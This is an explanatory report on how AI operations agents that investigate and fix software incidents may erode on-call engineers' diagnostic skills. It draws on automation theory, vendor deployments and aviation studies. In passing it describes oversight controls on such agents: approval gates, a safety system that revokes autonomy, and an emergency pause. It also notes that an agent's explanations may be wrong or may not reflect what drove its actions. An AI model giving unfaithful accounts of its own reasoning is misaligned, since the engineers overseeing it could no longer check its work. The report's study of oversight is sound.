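# Skill fade among on-call engineers when AI agents resolve most incidents

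## On-call work and what AI agents now do of it

Skill fade is the loss of an ability through disuse. For on-call engineers, who must respond within minutes when a running software service fails, the main concern is diagnosis, which means working out what is causing a failure. Stopping the failure's effects is a separate task called mitigation. Many on-call engineers are site reliability engineers (SREs), software engineers whose job is to keep services running. They handle incidents, which are service failures, or threats of one, that need a response. At several large software companies, AI systems called operations agents now do a good part of this work, investigating incidents and proposing or carrying out fixes.

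Engineers remain responsible for whatever the agents cannot handle. In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026), a former SRE at LinkedIn, sees a problem with this because routine incidents let responders safely develop an intuition for how their systems behave and fail. If agents handle the routine incidents, an engineer who has to step in on a novel failure, one whose cause matches no past incident or written procedure, will have had less practice. How much this matters depends on what engineers learn from routine incidents and how many of those incidents agents actually handle.

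### One incident, handled by a person

An engineer on call keeps a phone within reach, day and night. *Being On-Call*, a chapter in Google's 2016 handbook for site reliability engineers, gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users touch directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. A promised uptime of 99.99% leaves little slack, since it allows only about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter.

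Chan and Cooper (2020), in *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*, reconstructed 20 incidents from written reviews and interviews with the first responders. In one of them, an SRE is in a meeting when she gets an alert that a front-end server is returning errors. While she looks at the service's health charts, many more alerts arrive. At this stage an engineer learns how the charts look on a bad day and which alerts are noise, which is mundane knowledge but hard to get any other way.

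The on-call engineer then triages the incident, judging how bad it is and whom to involve. The error charts show that the outage has hit a few locations, and she suspects it will get much worse if nobody acts, so she pulls in teammates and warns other teams. An engineer who has done this a few times knows which services depend on hers and how fast a local failure can spread.

She limits the damage before looking for the cause. A teammate steers traffic away from the unhealthy locations, which gives them time to investigate. Engineers also learn during mitigation what their tools actually do. In another case from the same study, an engineer tried to give a back-end service more quota but misunderstood the configuration tool and removed a server instead, which raised error rates in other locations.

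Then she tests hypotheses. She checks whether the errors come from the front end or the back end, and which production changes coincide with their start. She also checks whether the graph shows a step (something changed and stayed changed), a spike (something changed and then stopped) or a slope (a gradual rollout). She can answer most of these questions quickly from metrics. For the rest she uses logs, which record what the software did, and traces, which follow single requests through the system. From these she confirms that a new line of code is crashing jobs in the affected regions. She rolls the service back to its last stable version and checks that the errors stay away when the locations come back online. She had mitigated the outage in under 20 minutes. Testing hypotheses probably teaches the most, because the engineer has to predict how the service would behave if a theory were true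 and then see whether it does.

The last step is the postmortem, a written review of the timeline, the cause and the changes that should prevent a repeat. Google says an incident takes six hours of work on average, including root-cause analysis, bug fixes and the postmortem. For a 20-minute outage, then, most of an engineer's work comes after the outage has ended.

### The same incident with an operations agent

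Google built AI Operator to respond to an alert before any person does. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes the system in enough detail to trace how it would handle the front-end outage. Other agents first spend about two minutes collecting context on related anomalies, recent rollouts and similar past incidents. AI Operator then runs several investigations in parallel, whereas the SRE took her questions more or less one at a time. It reads logs, checks the state of production and inspects dependent jobs, guided by examples of how human experts handled similar incidents. It forms and tests hypotheses and arrives at a root cause, which in this case should be the new code.

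The agent then selects a mitigation, such as a rollback or a traffic drain. For critical operations, it can only propose a diagnosis and a fix, which an SRE must accept. For minor incidents, it acts without asking. In both cases, the action passes through a separate safety system, which does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions in progress. If the risk looks high, the safety system withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and sends the request to a person. For example, draining traffic from one location may be low-risk in normal conditions but dangerous at a regional peak.

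After the fix, AI Operator waits for a set period. If the alert clears, it stops; if not, it investigates again and forms a new plan. When it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its safe limits, it escalates at once and posts its full investigation history where the engineer will see it. A person must then handle the incident, a step called the take-over.

The front-end outage was critical to the service, so an SRE would presumably still have approved the rollback, but she would have joined at the end, after the agent had answered the questions about steps and slopes. Google displays the agent's reasoning as it works, and the engineer can comment on any step or redirect the agent. An engineer who follows along may learn a good deal, but she can also approve the fix after reading only the last line. Engineers also have less to do in the review after an incident. In *AI in SRE*,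 Malesevic and Heiser describe agents that draft postmortems, prepare handoff documents and generate new playbooks (written procedures for known problems) from incidents.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues place such systems on a five-level scale. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents.

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves the fix | Who carries it out | Who directs multi-step work on novel failures |
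|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| L1, assisted | Agent | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| L2, partial autonomy | Agent | Engineer | Agent | Engineer |
| L3, high autonomy | Agent | Agent, in well-defined cases | Agent | Engineer |
| L4, full autonomy | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Google treats the move from L2 to L3 as the critical one, because from L3 on, changes reach production without a person's approval. But practice at diagnosis changes most between L0 and L1, when the agent takes over the investigation from the engineer. Engineers still do some testing at L1, where Google's tool offers them one credible lead and suggests how to verify it. This was enough to shorten the mean time to mitigate (MTTM), the average time from the start of an incident until its effect on users stops.

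*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent built by Amazon's Kiro team that diagnoses incidents but does not fix them. Kiro is a set of AI coding tools, and the team runs the service that carries users' requests to the underlying AI models. A dispatcher program starts an agent session for each ticket, and the agent picks the relevant playbook from an index of 107. Overall, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. In one incident, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because one model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent measured the problem, ruled out competing explanations and posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, with each claim linked to the query behind it.

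The diagnosis did not settle whether a production bug or capacity scaling was stalling the responses, and the on-call engineer had to choose between fixing the bug and escalating. The engineer read the brief and answered in one sentence. This was a real decision, and it rested on evidence that the agent had selected.

Somarouthu also gives a reason not to count every agent investigation as lost practice. A week earlier, the agent had matched every stream error to its routing record and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two serving cells, the isolated units that share the traffic. Somarouthu writes that an engineer could have done the same, but not on a weekend night, in the middle of an incident, across dozens of accounts. Engineers don't lose practice when the agent does work that nobody would have done. The agent does change where the lessons go, because the system stores each correction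 from an engineer and supplies it to every later session. After a novel failure, the agent also drafts a playbook for people to review. The reviewers still learn something from the draft, but their colleagues may never open it.

### How much agents resolve in late 2026

Published figures do not yet show that AI agents resolve most incidents. *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (Microsoft, 2026) gives the largest count, reporting that the company's agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, "with up to 50% resolved autonomously". That percentage is a maximum, and Microsoft does not give the average. Its terms also vary. In March 2026 Microsoft reported more than 35,000 incidents "mitigated", and in April it described more than 35,000 as "handled autonomously" over nine months. Half of 1.5 million would be 750,000. Fast growth over the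 summer may explain part of the gap, but the counts may also measure different things, because an agent can process an incident without mitigating it, or mitigate it without resolving it.

Cognition reports similar proportions for the agent it sells, Devin Oncall. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent handled 50% of incidents from start to finish at the investment platform AngelList. The chief technology officer of Reducto, another customer, says that engineers there mostly no longer get paged. At RV Tech, a joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, engineers used to do the first investigation of customer reports by hand and now review the agent's analysis. Google reports that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents but does not say what share it resolved.

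AI agents' ability is no longer the obvious limit on fixing well-defined faults. SREGym-Lite, a benchmark of 17 faults in live systems, requires an agent to find the root cause and repair the system in the same run. Devin Oncall solved all 17 in October 2026, whereas the previous generation of models had solved 50–60%. Production is messier, and Rachleff and colleagues write that agents there still stop at the first plausible cause, so Cognition runs a second agent to challenge the first one's reasoning. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) likewise finds AI excellent at reading logs but weaker at telling causation from correlation.

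Most vendors still require a person to approve or make any change. The Ops Agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, proposes the exact operation, the target and the rollback steps, and nothing runs until someone approves. Another AWS design automates everything from detection to a deployed code fix, except that a person must approve the code change. The debugging agent that Microsoft added to its Container Apps hosting service in November 2026 cannot change anything, according to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* announcements. Nawaz Dhandala, who runs the monitoring company OneUptime, said on the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026) that he would now give an agent the pager, which he would not have done six months earlier, but that fixes to production still need a human. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that NeuBird's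 new product goes further on coordination. It makes an agent the incident commander, a role in which a person normally directs the response, and the agent calls people in when it needs their judgment.

These are keen adopters, and often sellers, of AI agents. In a survey for Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026), practitioners overwhelmingly saw value in AI for spotting anomalies and helping with root causes, but had concerns about letting it act without oversight. In a vendor's survey release that Business Wire carried in April 2026, an executive said that most organizations still resolve incidents the way they did five years ago.

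The premise that AI agents handle most incidents holds fairly well for first investigations at companies that have fully adopted them, and for full resolution at a few customers such as Reducto. Elsewhere, the best published result is about half. Skill fade depends more on the share of incidents that agents investigate than on the share they resolve, because an engineer who approves every fix may still have diagnosed none of the failures.

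### Three kinds of loss, and inattention

People who worry about how agents affect engineers' skills often conflate several problems. An example from Darin Pope, a host of DevOps Paradox, helps distinguish them. In it, a program crashes because a value is missing. The agent proposes a check that skips missing values, when it should have investigated why an upstream component failed to supply one. The check would stop the crash without fixing the underlying fault. Four engineers might each approve it for a different reason.

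Two years ago, one of the engineers would have caught the fault, because she routinely traced such faults to their source. She has lost that habit, an example of skill fade, after a long stretch of approving the AI agents' proposals.

Her colleague does ask what lies upstream, but he looks in the wrong place because he doesn't know the team replaced that component in the spring. His method is sound, but his knowledge of the system is outdated. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* supports this distinction. It treats troubleshooting as a general method plus knowledge of the particular system, and says the method alone usually works less well. An engineer can plausibly relearn the method on any system, but can update their knowledge of this service only by working with it or getting a good briefing on it. This problem predates agents. In 2016 Google was already warning that engineers who spend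 long periods out of touch with production discover the gaps in their knowledge only when an incident occurs. Those gaps develop sooner when systems change faster, and at OneUptime 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it.

The newest member of the team joined after the team began using the agent. He has never traced a fault upstream, so he has no skill at it to fade or become outdated. For him, tracing faults is a never-learned skill, an ability that newcomers do not acquire because the agent does the work that used to teach it. A study that tested the same engineers before and after an agent's arrival would miss this loss, because the newcomers were not there for the first test.

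The fourth engineer knows how to diagnose faults and knows the current system, but she approves the ninth proposal of the night without checking it because the first eight were fine. Given the same evidence, some time and no proposal, she would find the fault. Google describes the same temptation without AI: when an alert fires for the fourth time in a week and an outside system caused the previous three, an engineer readily blames that system again. In the SREcon talk *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko (2026) lists two separate complaints: senior engineers' skills degrade from over-reliance, and people rubber-stamp AI suggestions. More practice at diagnosis might help the first three engineers, but it would do little for the fourth, who needs fewer proposals to approve or an approval process that requires her to examine each one.

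## Theory: why automation removes the practice it later demands

The worry that automation takes away the practice people need when it fails is more than 40 years old. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised it about process plants, where control-room operators oversee, for example, a chemical process that mostly runs itself. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected. According to Great Circle (2026), an incident-management consultancy, John Allspaw later brought her ideas to the engineers who run software services.

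### The tasks nobody could automate

Bainbridge begins with designers who see operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them. These designers can't think how to automate everything, so operators are left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support. Mostly, operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

Some vendors of operations agents seem to share that attitude. Great Circle cites Fred Hebert's observation that vendors market coding assistants as partners for the engineer, but operations tools as replacements for the work. The tasks also divide much as Bainbridge describes. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents on a large cloud provider's network that resolve more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without a person. Rare and novel failures still go to engineers.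 InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) calls this pattern the Leftover Principle.

The incidents left for engineers are likely to be the hardest, partly because agents resolve the easy ones. Bainbridge adds that losing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. The same outage would then be harder for an engineer who no longer sees simpler ones. But an agent may hand over an incident only because it lacks permission to act, and a person may find that incident easy.

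Older automation in software left plenty for people to do. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, analyzed 189 incident reports involving automation and found that people had to intervene in 75% of them. That figure probably overstates how often automation needs help, since companies have little reason to write a report when an automatic fix works.

### Skill, knowledge and a current picture

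An operator who takes over from automation needs control skills, which fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which operators moved a process from one level to another. Experienced operators brought the output smoothly to its new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. A former expert who has only monitored the process may now control it like a beginner. They would also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

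Little on-call work requires this kind of touch. A rollback can be a single command, which works equally well whether or not the engineer is in practice. In the talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, compares the loss to forgetting a command's arguments during an incident and having to look them up. The confusion between fault and correction applies better to on-call work. An engineer who removes a server by mistake, like Chan and Cooper's, has to work out which errors came from the original failure and which from the attempted fix.

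Bainbridge's account of diagnosis fits on-call work more closely. Operators need adequate knowledge of the process to devise a new strategy for an unusual situation. They can retrieve that knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Bainbridge argues that classroom teaching without practical exercises is inadequate because people probably won't understand or remember much of it. On-call engineers use their knowledge and get feedback on it by testing hypotheses during incidents.

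Great Circle extends the point from incidents to daily operations. Engineers who deploy, scale and tune a service incidentally learn its dependencies, how it fails and what it looks like when healthy. If agents take over that work, engineers could get worse at diagnosis even at a company that keeps agents out of incident response.

Someone who knows how a plant works may still not know what it is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They built up predictions and decisions about it that raw readings could not replace. An operator who has to act at once after a long spell of automatic control has not built these up and must decide on minimal information.

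On-call engineers have always had little time to prepare for an incident, since an alert can come at three in the morning. An AI agent adds to the difficulty because it may have moved traffic or restarted jobs before escalating, so the engineer has to reconstruct its actions as well as the fault. Reed describes the same problem with older automation that tries to fix a fault before paging anyone. The investigation history that Google's AI Operator posts should shorten this reconstruction, but even 15 minutes spent on it would exceed the downtime that a 99.99% target allows in a quarter.

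Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants, who had once run them by hand, were relying on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. At Google, setting up services in a new cluster of machines exposed new hires to a service's internals, so the task seemed a natural way to train them. But the training was only a by-product, and Google later automated the task for good reasons of speed and consistency. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's point to today's AI agents. He thinks the loss of skill is not yet visible because the agents' supervisors mostly learned the work by doing it.

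A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor it. If the computer weighs more factors and decides faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, as when an engineer approves a rollback because it looks reasonable.

### Bainbridge's remedies and their limits

Bainbridge recommends automating a shutdown where it is simple and cheap. The nearest equivalent in software is a rollback, which often removes the need for an urgent diagnosis. But rollbacks are becoming less dependable. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of changes land in quick succession, returning to the last good version may also remove security patches and fixes for other bugs.

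When operators must stabilize a process rather than stop it, she suggests that they gain time by using responses practiced until automatic. For example, an engineer might drain traffic from a failing location. This approach requires frequent practice and enough understanding of the possible failures to know that the responses cover them.

Her first suggestion for preserving skills is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At one plant she knew, operators did this without being asked, switching the process to manual at night unless managers were present. If a company finds the idea laughable, she writes, it must provide a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process. Training for faults that appear as changes over time requires a simulator that also changes over time, and training for fast, accurate reactions requires a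 highly realistic one.

The main limit on simulators is that "unknown faults cannot be simulated." For example, engineers at Google configured a storage cluster to leave the first disk in each machine unused. A year later, an automated process treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data, and it wiped the cluster. Copies elsewhere saved the data. A trainer could easily build an exercise from this accident now, but building it beforehand would have required foreseeing the hidden assumption.

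Bainbridge therefore wants training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Trainers can use rare, unfamiliar faults so that trainees practice solving problems from the available information. Learning to recognize known faults is not enough, and neither is learning procedures, because no set of procedures covers everything. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Reed sees the same contradiction when companies tell responders to "just run the runbook" (the written procedure) and then expect expertise from them. Agents make this contradiction worse because they can already follow many runbooks.

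When alarms are frequent, operators practice as part of their normal work. The most successful automatic systems rarely need an operator, so they may require the greatest investment in training, even though training seems least necessary there. A company that buys an agent to save engineers' time may not want to use much of that time for exercises.

### Where a software service differs from a plant

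A process plant's basic behavior changes slowly, so an operator who practiced in January still knows most of it in June. Software can change daily. Google counted more than a thousand changes a day to the systems involved in its cluster setups. Outdated system knowledge is therefore a bigger risk for on-call engineers than for plant operators, and a generic simulator would not correct it. But some of what engineers knew would have gone out of date even without the agent, so that part of the loss should not be attributed to automation.

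On-call engineers usually have minutes to respond, while a plant operator facing a sudden fault may have seconds. This extra time weakens the comparison between them, since Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure. However, Google Cloud describes heavy pressure to mitigate soon after acknowledging a page, and Friedrichsen argues that stress and a culture of urgency can prevent careful analysis even when no physical process requires a fast response. The comparison probably holds best for outages that engineers cannot mitigate until they know the cause. If they can move traffic elsewhere first, an engineer who is out of practice has time to work out what went wrong.

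A larger difference is that an agent can explain itself. Bainbridge argued that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. AI Operator partly meets this requirement by displaying its reasoning as it works.

Explanations help only if they are accurate and people read them critically. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an explanation can be wrong, can anchor the reader's judgment, and may not reflect what drove the agent's actions. Friedrichsen describes plans of 50 to several hundred lines, all written in the same confident tone, with an occasional error deep inside.

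Engineers may learn less from reading even an accurate explanation than from working out the answer themselves. Bainbridge cited memory research suggesting that people remember information better when they have had to process its meaning, and she wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they didn't have to think. She acknowledged that this was speculation, and engineers surely learn something from a good explanation of an unfamiliar fault. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, to prevent anchoring. For on-call engineers, this would also restore a little practice at diagnosis.

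### Google's version of the argument

Google adapted the argument in its 2016 handbook. As automation takes over more daily work, people lose direct contact with the system. When the automation fails, they react less fluently, and their mental models no longer match what the system is doing. Google added that this happens more when automation replaces manual actions than when a system is autonomous by design.

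If an engineer's script performs a database failover, the switch to a standby copy when the main one fails, the team assumes that someone could still do it by hand. That may stop being true over time as the functions needed for the manual steps disappear. If the database instead detects the fault and switches by itself, nobody plans on doing it manually. Google's advertising team once needed 30 to 90 minutes for each manual failover. After the team automated the job in 2009, 95% of failovers took under 30 seconds, and the team changed its applications to tolerate such interruptions. Losing the manual skill mattered little, because manual failover was now too slow to be useful.

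Operations agents mostly belong in the same category as the script. They read the logs and carry out the mitigations that engineers used to handle, and an engineer is expected to take over when an agent fails. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe an emergency control that lets SREs pause every agent action during a catastrophic outage. Using it assumes that people can still respond to the outage without the agents.

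Autonomy by design does not entirely remove the problem. Great Circle describes an auto-scaler (a program that adds servers as load rises) that starts so many servers that they overwhelm the database behind them. The new servers time out before they are ready, and the auto-scaler tries again, creating a loop. The engineers who respond must understand scaling behavior they have not thought about since the auto-scaler took over.

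Google's more recent position is less favorable to manual practice. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual intervention skills that cannot scale. They want SREs to design safety limits for agents and curate the verified examples used to evaluate them. Their argument makes sense for work that will never return to people, such as the old database failovers. It is less convincing for diagnosis, since their system escalates failures it cannot explain. An expert who verifies an agent's diagnosis also needs to know what a correct one looks like.

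### How much practice remains

Suppose eight engineers share 24 incidents a month. That makes 288 a year, or 36 each, about one every ten days. If an agent resolves 90%, each engineer handles 3.6 a year, one every 14 weeks, and those are mostly the hard ones. The result depends heavily on the agent's share:

| Share the agent resolves | Incidents per engineer per year | Average gap between them |
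|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 10 days |
| 50% | 18 | 3 weeks |
| 75% | 9 | 6 weeks |
| 90% | 3.6 | 14 weeks |
| 95% | 1.8 | 29 weeks |
| 99% | 0.36 | 2.8 years |

Automating the first 50% of incidents removes 18 a year per engineer but still leaves one every three weeks. Going from 90% to 95% removes fewer than two a year but doubles the average gap between incidents. Some gaps can be much longer than average by chance. If incidents arrive at random, each engineer at 90% automation has about a one in six chance of going six months without any, which would typically happen to one person in a team of eight.

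A share of 90% is still high for a whole service, because Malik's figure covers only well-understood kinds of failure. If those made up 60% of incidents and the agent resolved 90% of them and none of the rest, its overall share would be 54%. Each engineer would then handle about 17 incidents a year.

The number of incidents may change too. In a simple model reported by InfoQ, it depends on the number of changes and the chance that each causes a failure. Papapanagiotou and colleagues are preparing for up to four times the current pace of development. If changes quadrupled and each was as risky as before, the team would face 96 incidents a month. An agent that resolved 90% would leave each engineer 14.4 a year, or about one every three and a half weeks. Reed says the main effect of AI on his work so far has been more incidents.

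This arithmetic measures opportunities to practice, which are only a rough guide to skill. An engineer may learn more from one difficult outage than from ten restarts, and several engineers may work on the same outage. But an engineer who starts from the agent's notes may get less practice from an incident than the table implies.

### What the theory predicts

If Bainbridge is right, engineers who have spent a long time approving an agent's proposals should diagnose unfamiliar faults more slowly or less accurately without the agent than similar engineers who kept investigating incidents themselves. The gap should widen the longer they go without diagnosing faults. Newcomers who joined after the agent was introduced should do worse than earlier newcomers did at the same stage. A company could miss these effects if it looked only at mean time to mitigate, because faster handling of routine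 incidents could lower the average even while novel failures took longer.

It would count against the theory if engineers handled unfamiliar faults as well after a year of supervising an agent as they did before. It would also count against it if engineers who only read the agent's investigations did as well as those who run their own, which would suggest that explanations can replace practice. A third finding against it would be that the incidents agents escalate are no harder for people than the ones agents resolve.

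Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that critics overstate the effects and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate search results, whereas an agent prompts them to authorize actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison, but it does not show how large the effect is.

Bainbridge's paper gives no rate at which diagnostic skill declines, so it does not establish whether one hard incident every 14 weeks is enough to keep an engineer competent. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted, a method better suited to finding problems than to measuring how fast they develop. Great Circle's example of an engineer whose knowledge is six months out of date is only an illustration.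 Answering the question therefore requires tests of people, such as the experiments on pilots. The timing of such tests matters, because finding no decline a few months after an agent arrived could mean either that skills last or that engineers were still relying on what they learned before it arrived.

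## Aviation evidence: which skills pilots lose when they stop using them

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising automation and must take over when it fails, so they are a natural group for testing Bainbridge's theory. Researchers can put them in a simulator, turn off the automation and count their errors. The aviation studies did not test engineers, so they apply to on-call work only by analogy. They do address whether all of an expert's skills fade alike, which the theory leaves open.

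Pilots who rarely fly by hand can apparently still do it fairly well, though they are somewhat rusty. They do worse at keeping track of where they are, working out what comes next and making sense of instruments that disagree.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

The clearest evidence for this split comes from Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They tested 16 working 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along a programmed route. The simulated airport was Memphis, where most of the pilots had never flown. Each pilot had a copilot who carried out routine requests but, on the researchers' instructions, gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

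To test hand-flying, the researchers compared three levels of automation. At the highest, which pilots used only for the arrival, the autopilot flew the route. At the middle level, pilots moved the controls themselves but followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. At the lowest, they turned off the flight director too and flew from the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data. Straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude counted as an error, as did drifting so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. The table gives the share of assignments with at least one error.

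| Phase and assignment | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: runway alignment | | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: descent path | | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | | 0% | 0% |
| Missed approach: course | | 6% | 13% |
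| Missed approach: speed | | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | | 0% | 6% |

Only one of these differences was statistically significant, and it occurred during the missed approach, when a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. Pilots on raw data missed 38% of their speed assignments during that climb, against 6% with the flight director, so their odds of an error were nine times as high. These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text reverses the two conditions, but the table is more plausible because flying on raw data is harder.

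Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were largely intact, even though only two of the 16 pilots said they practiced on raw data at least sometimes. Over all three phases, pilots missed 34 of 336 assignments on raw data and 19 of 336 with the flight director. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a moderate decline could easily go undetected in a sample of 16.

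The researchers then took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons on the ground. This method requires a pilot to follow the flight's progress closely and reset the equipment at each point along the route. All 16 had learned it in their early training, and none still practiced it.

The pilots remembered how to work the equipment. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. But seven got the missed approach point wrong, the place where a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing. Six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude printed on the chart. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without these errors. The serious mistakes came when pilots no longer checked the chart, worked out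 where they were or decided what had to happen next, tasks the computer normally does for them.

Finally, the researchers introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that would have warned of them.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lags | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
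| Pilot's heading indicator is off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings are wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they differed in what they did next. Correct altimeters were available elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five pilots who didn't look at them strayed from their altitude. With the airspeed fault, 15 of the 16 pilots worked out the problem, but the diagnosis was less useful because it came late. Fifteen pilots followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall, and half of them set off that warning between 4 and 13 times.

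Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they did no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for other failures.

### Fading skill or wandering attention

The study tested each pilot once, with no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group that still navigated by beacon, so it can't directly show that anyone got worse. The case for skill fade is that all the pilots had once qualified in these skills and had since stopped practicing them. Some of the contrast with hand-flying may exist because finding the missed approach point by beacon could be harder than holding a speed. Three of the 16 pilots did not report much early training in handling puzzling instruments, so they may never have learned that skill.

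Inattention is another possible explanation, since the pilots who read out an altitude but did not descend had not forgotten how to descend. About every two minutes, except during the instrument faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. Unrelated thoughts made up 20% of answers on autopilot, 12% when pilots flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew on raw data. In the navigation test, the share was 20% with the computer and 5% without it. Designers meant cockpit automation to free pilots to plan ahead, but *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes a companion study from the same simulator sessions in which pilots' minds sometimes wandered instead.

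Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (r = 0.76). Unrelated thoughts were not linked to hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their navigation and diagnostic skills depends on whether they mentally follow along while the automation works.

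That is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it, because the pilots weren't assigned to daydream or pay attention. A less capable or less conscientious pilot might both daydream more and navigate worse. A pilot who was distracted in the simulator that day could also make a navigation error without having lost any skill. Distraction is a weaker explanation for the stall warnings, since a shaking control column is hard to ignore. The figures are also imprecise because there were only 16 pilots, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.56 runs from about 0.09 to 0.83.

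Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them after four months without any flying (*The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, 1971, summarized by Casner and colleagues). Well-learned hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, but the pilots' ability to recall procedures, keep track of completed steps, picture the aircraft's position, calculate in their heads and recognize abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. The researchers concluded that pilots need to practice cognitive skills more often, however well they learned them at first.

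Aviation rules make the same distinction. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly alone in conditions that allow navigation by sight, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

This earlier experiment makes skill fade a more likely explanation for what Casner and colleagues saw. But its pilots stopped flying altogether, so it doesn't show how much skill people lose when they only supervise. A pilot who watches a flight computer still sees the route and can check it, much as an engineer can read an agent's investigation.

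### Hand-flying suffers too

Other researchers have found more weaknesses in pilots' hand-flying. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 pilots from one airline in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. They had to approach a runway in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, then abandon the landing because of low cloud. Examiners rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but weak, although none had failed the proficiency check they took just beforehand. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and agreed closely with the first on which pilots were weak.

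Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier airspeed (r = -0.44 between practice and airspeed variation, after controlling for total hours). Recent practice accounts for about 19% of the differences between pilots in that measure. It did not correlate significantly with how steadily they held the descent path or stayed lined up with the runway. Total flying hours did not correlate with any of the performance measures. Ebbatson examined more than 70 measures of performance and found twelve significant results, of which chance alone would produce about four.

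In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) also found that recent practice predicted hand-flying skill better than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots, who spend many hours in the air but make few landings, flew instrument approaches less accurately than short-haul pilots.

Neither study controlled who got the practice. Ebbatson notes that a pilot's attitude to risk may affect how often they switch off the autopilot, so some of the steadier pilots may have practiced more because they were already good. Pilots in the study described a "catch 22" in which flying by hand risks errors and adds workload, while leaving the automation on lets their skills decay. When asked, 77% said that flying highly automated aircraft had made their own skills worse.

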